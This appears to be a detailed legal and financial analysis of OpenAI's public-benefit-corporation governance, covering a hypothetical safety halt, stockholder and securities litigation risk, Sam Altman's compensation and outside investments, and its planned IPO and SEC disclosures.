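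Legal scholars have not settled the matter. In 2014 Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued that a PBC's directors need not sell to the highest bidder, and Cook relied on his article. Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested the same year that courts might defer to directors on how to divide value between stockholders and the public, but still ask whether the directors had acted reasonably to maximize the total. They were writing about sales of companies, but a court applying their idea to a halt would accept the directors' decision to put safety first and might ask whether a cheaper precaution, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers, would have worked as well. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, evidently thinks a charter can put the mission first, since he signed Not For Private Gain's letter.

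A court would probably uphold the clause, though this is much less certain than the protection for a balanced decision. It might instead avoid the question by relying on section 365(b), as Cook did with the standard for sales of control. If the court struck down the clause, the ordinary balancing duty would apply, which already gives directors plenty of discretion to halt a dangerous model.

### The committee's contract and the Moelis litigation

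A stockholder could separately challenge the contract that gives the committee its right to halt a release, arguing that OpenAI Group's board had signed away authority that section 141(a) gives to directors.

The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund made this argument against Moelis & Company, the investment bank that later advised Delaware on OpenAI's recapitalization. Before going public in 2014, the bank agreed to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that these approval rights violated section 141(a), because together they left the board unable to run the company without him. The judge added that the bank could have put most of these rights in its charter.

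Companies had signed many agreements of this kind, and the legislature responded within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a corporation contract with a stockholder not to take certain actions without consent, if its charter could lawfully have contained the same restriction. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Moelis because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether the approval rights had violated section 141(a).

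OpenAI's recapitalization came after the new law, so a challenge like the one in Moelis would probably fail. The right to stop a release is also narrower than the veto in Moelis, which covered nearly everything the company did. But section 122(18) does not release directors from their fiduciary duties when they sign or carry out such a contract. Stockholders who lost on section 141(a) could still argue that the directors breached their balancing duty by complying with the halt, and section 365(b) would govern that claim.

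Timing could matter too, because Delaware's courts usually allow about three years to bring a claim of this sort. If the period began when the parties signed the contract around October 2025, it would end in late 2028, perhaps little more than a year after a listing.

### Whether the Foundation is liable as the controller

Delaware law treats anyone who can choose a majority of the board as a controlling stockholder, however little of the equity they own. The Foundation qualifies because, by OpenAI's account, it can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. Controllers owe duties to the other stockholders in some situations, but control does not make them responsible for everything the company does.

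The Foundation would be most exposed if OpenAI Group's directors refused to carry out the halt and it replaced them with people who would. The closest precedent is *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), which involved a retailer whose majority stockholder was the investor Eddie Lampert. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate one of the company's two businesses. Lampert thought this would destroy value, so he removed two directors and changed the bylaws to obstruct the plan.

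The Court of Chancery held that a controller may usually vote as it likes to preserve the status quo. A controller that uses its votes to change the company's course must not harm the company or the other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met this standard because he had sincerely and reasonably tried to prevent a loss. He lost a separate claim over his later purchase of the other stockholders' shares for less than they were worth.

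Lampert, however, was trying to save the stockholders money, while the Foundation would know that a halt would cost them a great deal. It is uncertain whether that would count as knowing harm, because Sears Hometown was an ordinary corporation. It would be strange if it did at OpenAI Group, whose charter makes the mission one of the company's purposes and bars its own directors from considering money on the same question.

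Delaware's 2025 changes to section 144 give the Foundation further protection. They largely rule out damages against a controller for mere carelessness, which removes most of the financial risk from the gross negligence part of the *Sears Hometown* rule. They also create a safe harbor for transactions in which the controller has a special interest. To use it, the controller generally needs approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders, as Greco and Guarnera explain. The Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the statute, as Simmerman and colleagues note.

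OpenAI Group would struggle to use this safe harbor. It has no known directors from outside the Foundation's board to put on a committee, and investors who had just lost 30% would be unlikely to vote for the halt. But the Foundation would need the safe harbor only if the halt gave it something that other stockholders did not get. A plaintiff could argue that progress on the mission was such a benefit. A court might take that argument seriously, though it would be a weak basis for a self-dealing claim against a charity that had lost $66 billion.

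Stockholders could also accuse the Foundation of helping the directors breach their duties, but Cook's ruling makes this difficult. A director who meets the conditions of section 365(b) has satisfied the duty, so there is no breach that anyone else could have assisted. Cook dismissed the claim against MPower's lenders for this reason.

The Foundation's own share sales could cause it more trouble than the halt. It will presumably sell stock to pay for some of its grants, and its directors would hear about a possible halt before the market did. If it sold $1 billion of shares at $83 shortly before the announcement, it would avoid a $300 million loss at the expense of the buyers. That could lead to insider trading claims under federal law and a suit in Delaware to recover the gain. The Foundation could reduce this risk by committing to a schedule of sales well in advance.

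### Whether OpenAI warned investors

In a securities-fraud suit, investors would need to show only that OpenAI had misled them about the chance of a halt, not that the halt was wrong. Section 367 does not apply to such a suit, so an investor with one share could bring it, usually on behalf of everyone who bought shares during the same period.

Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must prove that the company made a materially misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Silence alone is not enough, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

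Investors who can trace their shares to the offering have an easier claim under section 11 of the Securities Act. Section 11 covers errors in the registration statement, including omitting required facts, and investors do not have to prove intent. Someone who bought at $83 and sued while the price was $58.10 could claim up to $24.90 a share, less any part of the fall that OpenAI could show had another cause.

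If the prospectus clearly warned that a charity's committee could halt any model without regard to stockholders' returns, most of these claims would fail. But a warning that the committee "could" delay a model might mislead investors if it left out the two delays that Kolter testified the committee had already requested. The federal appeals court that covers California has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over warnings that described a problem as hypothetical when it had already occurred.

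Executives' remarks could be even more damaging. If an executive told investors that the launch was on schedule, knowing that the committee had objected, the plaintiffs would have a strong case. They could also sue the Foundation, because federal law can make whoever controls a violator liable too, though good faith is a defense. Law firms often file such cases within days of a large fall in a share price, so OpenAI should expect this suit first. If the company settled, insurers would pay part of the settlement, and the company's current stockholders would bear the rest through the company.

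### If OpenAI released the model despite the warnings

Now suppose OpenAI's safety staff give the same warning, but the committee allows the release, OpenAI Group's directors go ahead to keep up with a competitor, and the shares rise 10%. The stockholders have made money, so hardly any would want to sue. The people most at risk from the model could not sue over the balancing duty, because section 365(b) gives them no claim.

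A safety-minded organization could get around this by buying stock. At $83 a share, it would need to invest about $2 million before the decision, and it would still own the shares after the case. But section 365(b) protects an informed and disinterested decision to release a model just as much as a decision to halt one.

The safety clause might give such a stockholder a better claim. The minimum holding in section 367 and the protection in section 365(b) both apply to the balancing requirement, but under the charter directors must not balance at all on safety issues. A holder of a single share could therefore argue that neither section applies, and that the directors broke the charter by letting revenue influence the release. No court has considered this argument. The plaintiff would also need evidence of the directors' reasons, and few boards would record in their minutes that they released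 a dangerous model to earn revenue.

Stockholders would be more interested in suing if the release led to a disaster and the stock price fell. They could accuse the directors of ignoring clear warnings, or the company of misleading the market about its precautions. But such a suit would mainly recover losses to the company or its investors. If attackers used the model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals and OpenAI Group lost $1 billion in value, the stockholders would be suing over the $1 billion. The hospitals would have to bring their own claims for negligence or a defective product, and prove that the model had caused the damage.

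Public authorities could act without owning stock or suffering a loss. The attorneys general could pursue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, or use consumer protection law against the company. California also has SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with it, and Not For Private Gain points out that the company faces penalties under the law if it does not follow the framework. The framework leaves out a promise in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks. OpenAI could therefore break that promise without being penalized for violating the Frontier Governance Framework.

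If OpenAI Group released the model over the committee's objection, the Foundation could sue to enforce its contract. The Foundation's board would have to authorize the suit, but nine of its 11 members are also directors of OpenAI Group. If those nine refused, the other two, Kolter and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, could try to sue on the Foundation's behalf. California's supreme court allowed a suit of this kind in *Holt*, where a minority of a charity's trustees sued the majority.

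## Sam Altman as a chief executive without equity

The safety halt in the example above would cost OpenAI Group's stockholders about $256 billion, but it would cost Sam Altman, the chief executive, almost nothing because he owns no shares in the company directly. He does have large investments in other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI.

### Altman's pay and the stake he never received

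The nonprofit reports Altman's pay on its tax returns, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects:

| Year | Salary | Other compensation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

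Altman's pay was $76,001 in 2023, not in 2024 as Fortune (2026) reports. The increase in 2024 came almost entirely from "other compensation", a category that usually covers benefits such as health insurance. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year does not explain the increase. It shows that Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo each received $140,000 for about five hours a week as directors, more than twice Altman's salary.

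Altman has said he gets paid "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024). At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he testified that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He did not mention a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run that had invested in OpenAI. He has since called this interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure".

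In September 2024, when OpenAI was considering ending the nonprofit's control, news reports suggested that Altman would get a large stake, most often put at 7%. A denial followed within days (Fortune, 2024). In November, Bloomberg Law was still referring to talks about a stake. But the October 2025 recapitalization went ahead without one, and OpenAI does not appear to have agreed to a grant by early December 2026. At the company's $852 billion valuation, 7% would be worth almost $60 billion.

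Altman told Vanity Fair that his lack of equity was a "big trust-destroying thing" and that he wished he had just taken the stock (reported in Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said most people do not think about the world that way. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true" and said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

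### The original reason and whether it still applies

Altman has explained his lack of equity by saying that the nonprofit's board needed a majority of directors without a financial interest in the for-profit company. This was OpenAI's own rule, announced with the for-profit company in 2019, and it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the company at one time. Directors with stakes also could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

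The rule limited how many directors could hold stakes but did not single out the chief executive. In 2022 the nonprofit had nine directors. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever held stakes, and if Altman had held one too, the three would still have been a minority. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six, and a third stake would have broken the rule. The voting restriction was probably the better reason for Altman not to hold a stake, because a chief executive with one could not have voted on some of the board's most important decisions.

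Both reasons are weak under the new structure. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but Altman cannot count toward that majority because he works for the company, so giving him stock would not change the number of independent directors. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return listed eight of nine directors as independent, and Altman was presumably the ninth.

Delaware's PBC law is not an obstacle either, because under section 365 a director's stock creates a conflict of interest only if it would create one at an ordinary corporation. Altman could therefore own shares and still vote on whether to release a model, but he would have a conflict in a vote on his own stock grant, or on a merger that paid more for his shares than for everyone else's.

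Tax law is a bigger obstacle to a large grant. Altman is a director of a charity, and federal law penalizes charity insiders who receive more than their services are worth, including through a company the charity controls. An insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if he does not return it in time. The pay is much harder to challenge if independent directors approve it, compare it with pay elsewhere and record their reasons. OpenAI reported following these steps for Altman's salary, which was an easy case. For $60 billion of stock, the directors could point to founders who own larger shares of their companies, but most of those founders got their stock when it was worth very little.

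### The arguments for and against giving him stock

The usual argument for equity is that it ties a manager's wealth to the company's value. A chief executive who owns 7% of the company loses $70 million for every $1 billion wasted on a bad acquisition or an overpriced data center, while one on a fixed salary loses nothing. Investors also like stock that a manager earns over several years, because it gives the manager a reason to stay. Karthee Madasamy, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2024) that a grant to Altman would not have been unusual, and that it was odd that he had no equity already.

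The argument against giving Altman equity is that the same incentive would also affect his safety decisions. With a 7% stake, he would lose about $18 billion in the hypothetical safety halt. He might sincerely try to follow the charter's safety clause and still find the arguments for releasing the model a little more convincing than he otherwise would. The other directors rely on him for much of what they know about the company, so even a small bias could affect their decision too.

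Research on executive ownership gives some support to the case for equity, but less than investors often assume. *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) compared 371 large American companies. Market value relative to assets rose as directors' combined stake went from zero to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and then rose again more slowly. One explanation is that a small stake makes managers care about the share price, while a larger one also makes them hard to remove. At OpenAI, a stake would have little effect on whether the board could remove Altman, because the Foundation appoints the directors regardless of who owns the ordinary shares.

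A correlation like this does not show that giving managers stock makes a company more valuable, because managers of promising companies may choose to hold more stock. *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership and the Link Between Ownership and Performance* (Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia, 1999) followed companies over time and no longer found a clear effect of ownership on performance after allowing for lasting differences between the companies.

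The evidence from banking bears more directly on the worry about safety. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with stockholders' did no better in the financial crisis that began in 2007, and by some measures did worse. The executives had mostly kept their shares and lost a great deal of money. Large stakes evidently did not make them see the danger, which suggests that giving Altman stock would not protect investors against a disaster he did not expect.

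None of these studies measured whether managers with stock give up more of a mission to protect profits. They also mostly compared managers who owned some stock with managers who owned more, so they provide little evidence about someone who owns almost none. The argument that equity would weaken Altman's commitment to the mission is plausible, but it is based more on reasoning about incentives than on direct evidence.

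Altman's conduct is hard to interpret. In the Vanity Fair interview he said that OpenAI would put the mission first even if the stock "falls a lot", and that it would accept slower revenue growth than it could achieve. He had said in September 2026 that, with so much happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". An executive waiting to sell $60 billion of stock would probably have been more reluctant to say that. But Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether future dangers were easier to talk about than present concerns, and noted that investors had put in more than $180 billion with no exit in sight.

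Even without equity, a chief executive who wants to keep his staff has reason to care about the share price. Many OpenAI employees own shares, and Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the Musk trial. A chief executive who wants influence or a place in history may also be as reluctant to delay a major model as one who wants money.

### His investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

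Altman is rich without OpenAI stock. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.1 billion, thanks partly to early investments in the payments company Stripe, the discussion site Reddit and the nuclear fusion company Helion. In 2024 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth. Several of his investments have involved OpenAI:

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
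| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion (nuclear fusion) | One of its largest investors | OpenAI may buy up to 50 gigawatts of its electricity by 2035 |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | A stake held by his family office | Altman sought OpenAI's involvement |
| Reddit | About 8.7% before it went public in 2024 | OpenAI licenses its content |
| Retro Biosciences (longevity research) | Provided its first $180 million | The two companies developed a biology model together |
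| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | Co-founder | OpenAI invested in January 2026 |

The Helion case has drawn the most attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a roughly $500 million investment in Helion. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) summarizes the findings. OpenAI refused to invest but agreed to the electricity deal, which Helion then used to attract other investors, raising the value of Altman's stake. Some employees and directors had not known about the Helion and Stoke Space proposals or were uncomfortable with them.

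The refusal is a good sign because it shows that people at OpenAI could say no to their chief executive on a matter that affected his own wealth. The electricity deal may also be sensible. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of power, and it would have the right, but no obligation, to buy 50 gigawatts, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. But Altman could gain from the announcement even if Helion never delivered any electricity.

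Owning no OpenAI stock makes this kind of conflict worse. Suppose that OpenAI overpays a supplier by $1 billion, that the supplier's value rises by the same amount, and that Altman owns 10% of the supplier. He gains $100 million. As an OpenAI stockholder he would also bear part of the cost:

| Altman's stake in OpenAI | Gain on the supplier | Loss on OpenAI | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
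| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million gain |
| 7% | $100 million | $70 million | $30 million gain |
| 15% | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million loss |

More generally, if Altman owns a fraction *h* of the supplier and *s* of OpenAI, an overpayment of *X* earns him (*h* − *s*) × *X*. He profits whenever his stake in the supplier is larger than his stake in OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has overpaid any of these companies, but stockholders cannot count on Altman's losses to deter him, so they depend on other people to check the terms.

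### Conflict rules and outside scrutiny

OpenAI says the Foundation's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors and officers to disclose potential conflicts and complete a form every year, and that an audit committee of independent directors oversees the policy. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened the policy, after outside lawyers reviewed Altman's dismissal. When it announced its deal with Reddit two months later, it disclosed that Altman owned Reddit stock and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the talks and its independent directors had approved the deal.

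Delaware law encourages this procedure. If disinterested directors who know the material facts approve a deal in good faith, a stockholder will find it very hard to challenge the deal solely because another director had an interest in it. This works only if Altman or his staff tell the board what he owns. The report that some directors had not known about the Helion and Stoke Space proposals is therefore more worrying than the proposals themselves, though Altman may have told the audit committee and not the full board.

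The charity's tax return would not reveal most of these deals. On its 2024 return, the nonprofit had to state whether it had done business with an officer, an officer's relative, or a company in which such people owned more than 35%. OpenAI answered no to all three, even though it had signed the Reddit deal that year. The answers appear to be correct, because Altman owned far less than 35% of Reddit and Reddit's customer was OpenAI's for-profit side.

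In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining Altman's internal communications as part of an inquiry into whether OpenAI had misled investors around the time of his dismissal. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a public case. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition also raised conflicts of interest in a May 2026 request to California's attorney general. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) connected the renewed questions about Altman's investments with the approaching listing, which is reasonable because a listing would force OpenAI to answer some of them.

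### What a prospectus would have to show

The SEC's rules require a company going public to disclose what it pays its top executives, who owns its stock, and what business it does with insiders. In Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, presented this kind of scrutiny as an advantage of listing, saying that "people are checking your balance sheet". OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, so the public can't yet check Altman's interests this way.

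The pay section covers the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executives. It must include their salary, bonuses, stock grants and perks, and explain how the board decided on them. Altman's entry would probably be short unless OpenAI gave him stock before the listing. If it did, investors would see the grant's estimated value and any conditions, such as staying for a certain number of years.

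The ownership section lists every director, the top executives, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock. It counts "beneficial ownership", the power to vote shares or decide whether to sell them. The person with that power may not be the one who gains when the price rises. If Altman has no say over the shares that Y Combinator's fund owns, the table could list him with no stock, although he would earn a little money from them. Similar rules made his stake in Reddit public in 2024 because it was above 5%.

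The related-party section of a prospectus would be the most informative. A company must describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a top executive, a large stockholder or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. It must name the person, give the approximate value of their interest and describe how it reviews such deals. The section covers about three years in a first registration statement, so a prospectus based on OpenAI's 2026 accounts would include deals since January 2024.

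This requirement has gaps. An interest generally does not count if it comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, even when the stake is worth billions of dollars. If Altman still owned 8.7% of Reddit and had no other role there, OpenAI might not have to list the Reddit deal. OpenAI also would not have to list the Helion investment it refused to make, because the rule covers only completed and currently proposed transactions. It would probably have to list the electricity deal if Altman owned at least 10% of Helion.

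OpenAI might be wise to disclose more than the minimum. If its prospectus described Altman as having no stake in OpenAI but left out his stakes in its suppliers, an investor who later lost money could argue that the prospectus was misleading.

### Dario Amodei's shares and the giving pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven co-founders, has a more conventional financial interest in his company. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, as Lichtenberg reported from the filing. At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth about $19.9 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million other shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares in total and that each founder owns roughly 1.4%.

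A safety decision that cost Anthropic $1 billion would therefore cost Amodei about $14 million. That is a much smaller share of the loss than Altman would have borne with a 7% stake in OpenAI, but far more than Altman bears now. If Anthropic's shares fell 30%, Amodei would lose about $6 billion.

The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That would leave Amodei with about 48 million shares, worth $4 billion at the offering price, and reduce his part of a $1 billion loss to less than $3 million. The pledge makes it more believable that he is not running the company mainly to get rich. It does little to reduce the temptation in the meantime, because he still owns the shares until he gives them away, and such pledges are usually hard to enforce.

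Even a founder who keeps the pledge has a reason to care about the share price. Eighty percent of Amodei's shares were worth about $16 billion at $83 each. At half that price, the charities he supports would get $8 billion less. Someone who believes those charities save lives could feel this loss more strongly than a loss of personal wealth, and could persuade himself that the good the money would do justified a risky release. Altman has no OpenAI stock of his own, but he faces this pressure as a director of the Foundation, because its 26% stake pays for its grants.

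The founders' pledge also doesn't affect their control of Anthropic, because their votes come from a separate share with no economic value. Amodei could give away most of his fortune and keep his role in controlling the company.

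## OpenAI's draft registration and the disclosure it would require

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The Associated Press reported that the company made the announcement only because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI had not chosen a listing date, and said it might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". Submitting the draft early gave it the option to list sooner.

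Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could come as early as the fall (cited in Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). The expected date had slipped before the end of June. Dina (*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026) relayed reports that Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17% above the $852 billion at which investors then valued the company. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%.

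In August, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast. On 11 September, Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised" time to go public given everything happening with safety. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) described this as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year. In early November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

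On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) narrowed the date to the first half of 2027, without naming its source. A week later, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Brockman as calling 2027 "most likely". OpenAI had not published a registration statement by early December. It must do so at least 15 days before the road show, so a June 2027 listing would probably require a public filing by mid-May.

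### Why OpenAI has waited

Altman gave safety as the reason, saying OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. He spoke days after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the whole industry, and about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In June, as OpenAI filed its draft, he had also called for an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*.

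Safety was not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its listing. On 26 June, nearly a month before the break-in became public, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing, and that report was about price. Safety may still explain why OpenAI gave up the chance of an earlier listing, which Friar had left open in August.

OpenAI's finances gave it reasons both to list soon and to wait. The company had missed internal revenue targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios, which also described a disagreement between Altman and Friar over timing. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) noted that OpenAI's losses then widened sharply in the second quarter, while Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time. A prospectus would have shown investors those results. OpenAI could wait because it had raised $122 billion in March,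 which Friar said gave it flexibility. But Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Associated Press that the company had few other sources of the enormous capital its costs require.

Market conditions also got worse. SpaceX's shares traded unevenly after its listing, and three very large offerings were competing for the same money. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October the valuation was down to $1.25 trillion, and sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later OpenAI had cut its target to $20 billion and secured about $11 billion of it, and some investors had reduced their commitments (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). The round was still open on 1 December.

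The reduced valuation is still well above the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted, so that target alone does not explain the delay. But a price agreed with a few private investors is weak evidence of what the public would pay, and OpenAI may have doubted that the stock market would match it.

OpenAI has never publicly given its governance as a reason. Its remark that some things are easier as a private company could refer to governance, since a private company can halt a model without risking an immediate fall in its share price. It could equally refer to acquisitions or heavy spending.

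### How the SEC reviews a registration statement

SEC lawyers and accountants check the draft against a long list of required disclosures and send the company written comments. The company keeps revising the draft in response until the staff have no more questions. If OpenAI wrote only that the Foundation had "certain governance rights", the staff might ask it to list them and to explain whether stockholders could ever end them, but they would not ask OpenAI to give stockholders more votes.

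American states used to judge the merits of an offering too. In 1980, Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's offering because regulators thought them too risky. Congress ended that power in 1996 for shares listed on national exchanges, although states can still pursue fraud. A state official who dislikes OpenAI's structure can therefore write to the SEC but cannot block the sale of its shares in the state on those grounds.

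The SEC's main leverage is over timing. By law, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after the company files it. Most companies postpone that date and then ask the SEC to "accelerate" it to the day they want to start selling shares. In deciding whether to agree, the SEC must consider how much the public knows about the company, how easily buyers can understand their rights, and the protection of investors. An unusual structure could count against the request if the company explained it badly in the prospectus.

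Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to use this leverage against SpaceX by asking the SEC to delay acceleration (Warren, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026) listed a "flawed governance structure" among her reasons. SpaceX was trading by August. Even a refusal would not necessarily have stopped the listing, because a company can let the 20 days run out, as several did during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025. The SEC would then have to show that the registration statement was materially inaccurate or incomplete, and it could not do so by pointing to a strange structure that the company had described accurately and in full.

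The SEC has moved further away from judging companies' governance. In September 2025 it announced that it would not delay a company's offering over a requirement that investors arbitrate securities claims instead of suing, as long as the company disclosed the requirement.

The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues that disclosure is not enough for AI companies. It says a company that discloses a risk of catastrophe to humanity should not then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate that risk or stop deployment. The SEC can't judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, but postponing the share sale would not stop a release either, since OpenAI has been deploying its models with private money for years.

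### What the filing would have to disclose

An S-1 has to describe the rights attached to each class of stock, who controls the company, its important legal proceedings and the main risks of investing. For OpenAI, much of this would be new to the public:

| Subject | What OpenAI would have to explain | What is public now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election of directors | Class N's majority vote, and the outside holders' limited power of removal | The certificate of incorporation |
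| Safety and Security Committee | Its right to halt a release, and what a halt could cost investors | A summary in the California memorandum and Kolter's testimony, but not the contract |
| The Foundation's financial interest | Its ordinary shares and its warrant | The approximate value, but not the warrant's formula |
| Mission | When directors must ignore stockholders' returns | The safety clause, but not OpenAI's reading of it |
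| Promises to the states | Commitments that limit what the company can do | The California memorandum |

The documents attached to the S-1 might be more useful than the prospectus. A company must file its charter, bylaws and material contracts, and it usually has to file contracts with any stockholder named in the prospectus even if they are part of its ordinary business. The Foundation would certainly be named, so OpenAI would probably have to publish the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and the terms of the warrant. OpenAI could black out details that are immaterial and that it normally keeps private, but it would be hard to argue that the power to stop a product launch is immaterial. A listing could reveal documents that neither attorney general has published.

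SEC rules call for risk factors that are specific to the company and written in plain English. A useful warning would therefore explain that a charity's committee can stop a release, and not just that "our mission may sometimes conflict with profit." It would also explain that directors are not allowed to weigh investors' losses on safety issues, that nobody has defined those issues, and that no court has tested the clause that forbids this. It would add that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares without losing control. Investors would probably also want to know that the chief executive supports slowing frontier development in some circumstances.

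OpenAI would not have to estimate how likely any of this is. In the earlier example, a safety halt cuts the share price by 30%. At a valuation of $852 billion, the expected loss is about $2.6 billion (0.3%) if the halt has a 1% chance of happening, and about $51 billion (6%) if it has a 20% chance. The same carefully worded risk factor would fit both cases, and investors would have to guess which applied.

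The section on legal proceedings must cover material lawsuits and any that the company knows a government is planning, so it would presumably include Musk's appeal and California's lawsuit. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists two further inquiries that might belong there or among the risk factors. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. OpenAI would also need to describe the 2025 agreements carefully, since it would be wrong to say, for example, that California had "approved" its structure.

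The Foundation's tax status is a less obvious risk. Federal law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and some commentators speculated after the recapitalization that the OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity and considers the consequences of reclassification. A private foundation and its insiders may normally together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, which the tax rules measure mainly by its power to elect directors. Class N carries a majority of that power. A reclassified Foundation might therefore have to give up control or pay heavy taxes, and either would matter to investors far more than the sale of some ordinary shares. The risk looks remote, but a thorough prospectus would mention it.

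### Whether OpenAI would be a controlled company

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange define a controlled company in almost the same way, as one in which a single person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. The test ignores economic ownership, so the Foundation's 26% stake is irrelevant. According to Fried and Reiter's account of the certificate, a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the vote for directors, which meets the definition.

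OpenAI Group would almost certainly qualify, even if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares. The two possible objections are weak. Outside stockholders can help remove directors, but the exchanges' test covers only elections. An exchange might also doubt that a bare right to "appoint" directors, as the California memorandum describes the Foundation's power, counts as voting power, but the voting provision in the certificate resolves that doubt.

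A controlled company can claim an exemption from the usual requirements to have a majority of independent directors and independent oversight of executive pay and board nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee, and it must tell investors that it is using the exemption.

The exemption would make less difference to OpenAI than to most companies. Neither exchange requires independent directors to choose nominees when someone else has a legal right to do so, as the Foundation has here. The memorandum with California's attorney general separately requires an independent majority on OpenAI Group's board and calls for independent committees. OpenAI would still have to meet that majority requirement if it used Nasdaq's exemption.

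Using the exemption would make a difference to who decides what "independent" means. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's own board judges whether a director's outside interests matter. The exchanges also leave much to the board, but they set some fixed limits on business dealings:

- On the New York Stock Exchange, a director is not independent if he works for a company whose payments to or from the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of that other company's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.
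- On Nasdaq, the limit for an executive of the other company is $200,000 or 5% of the revenue of whichever company receives the money, again whichever is greater.

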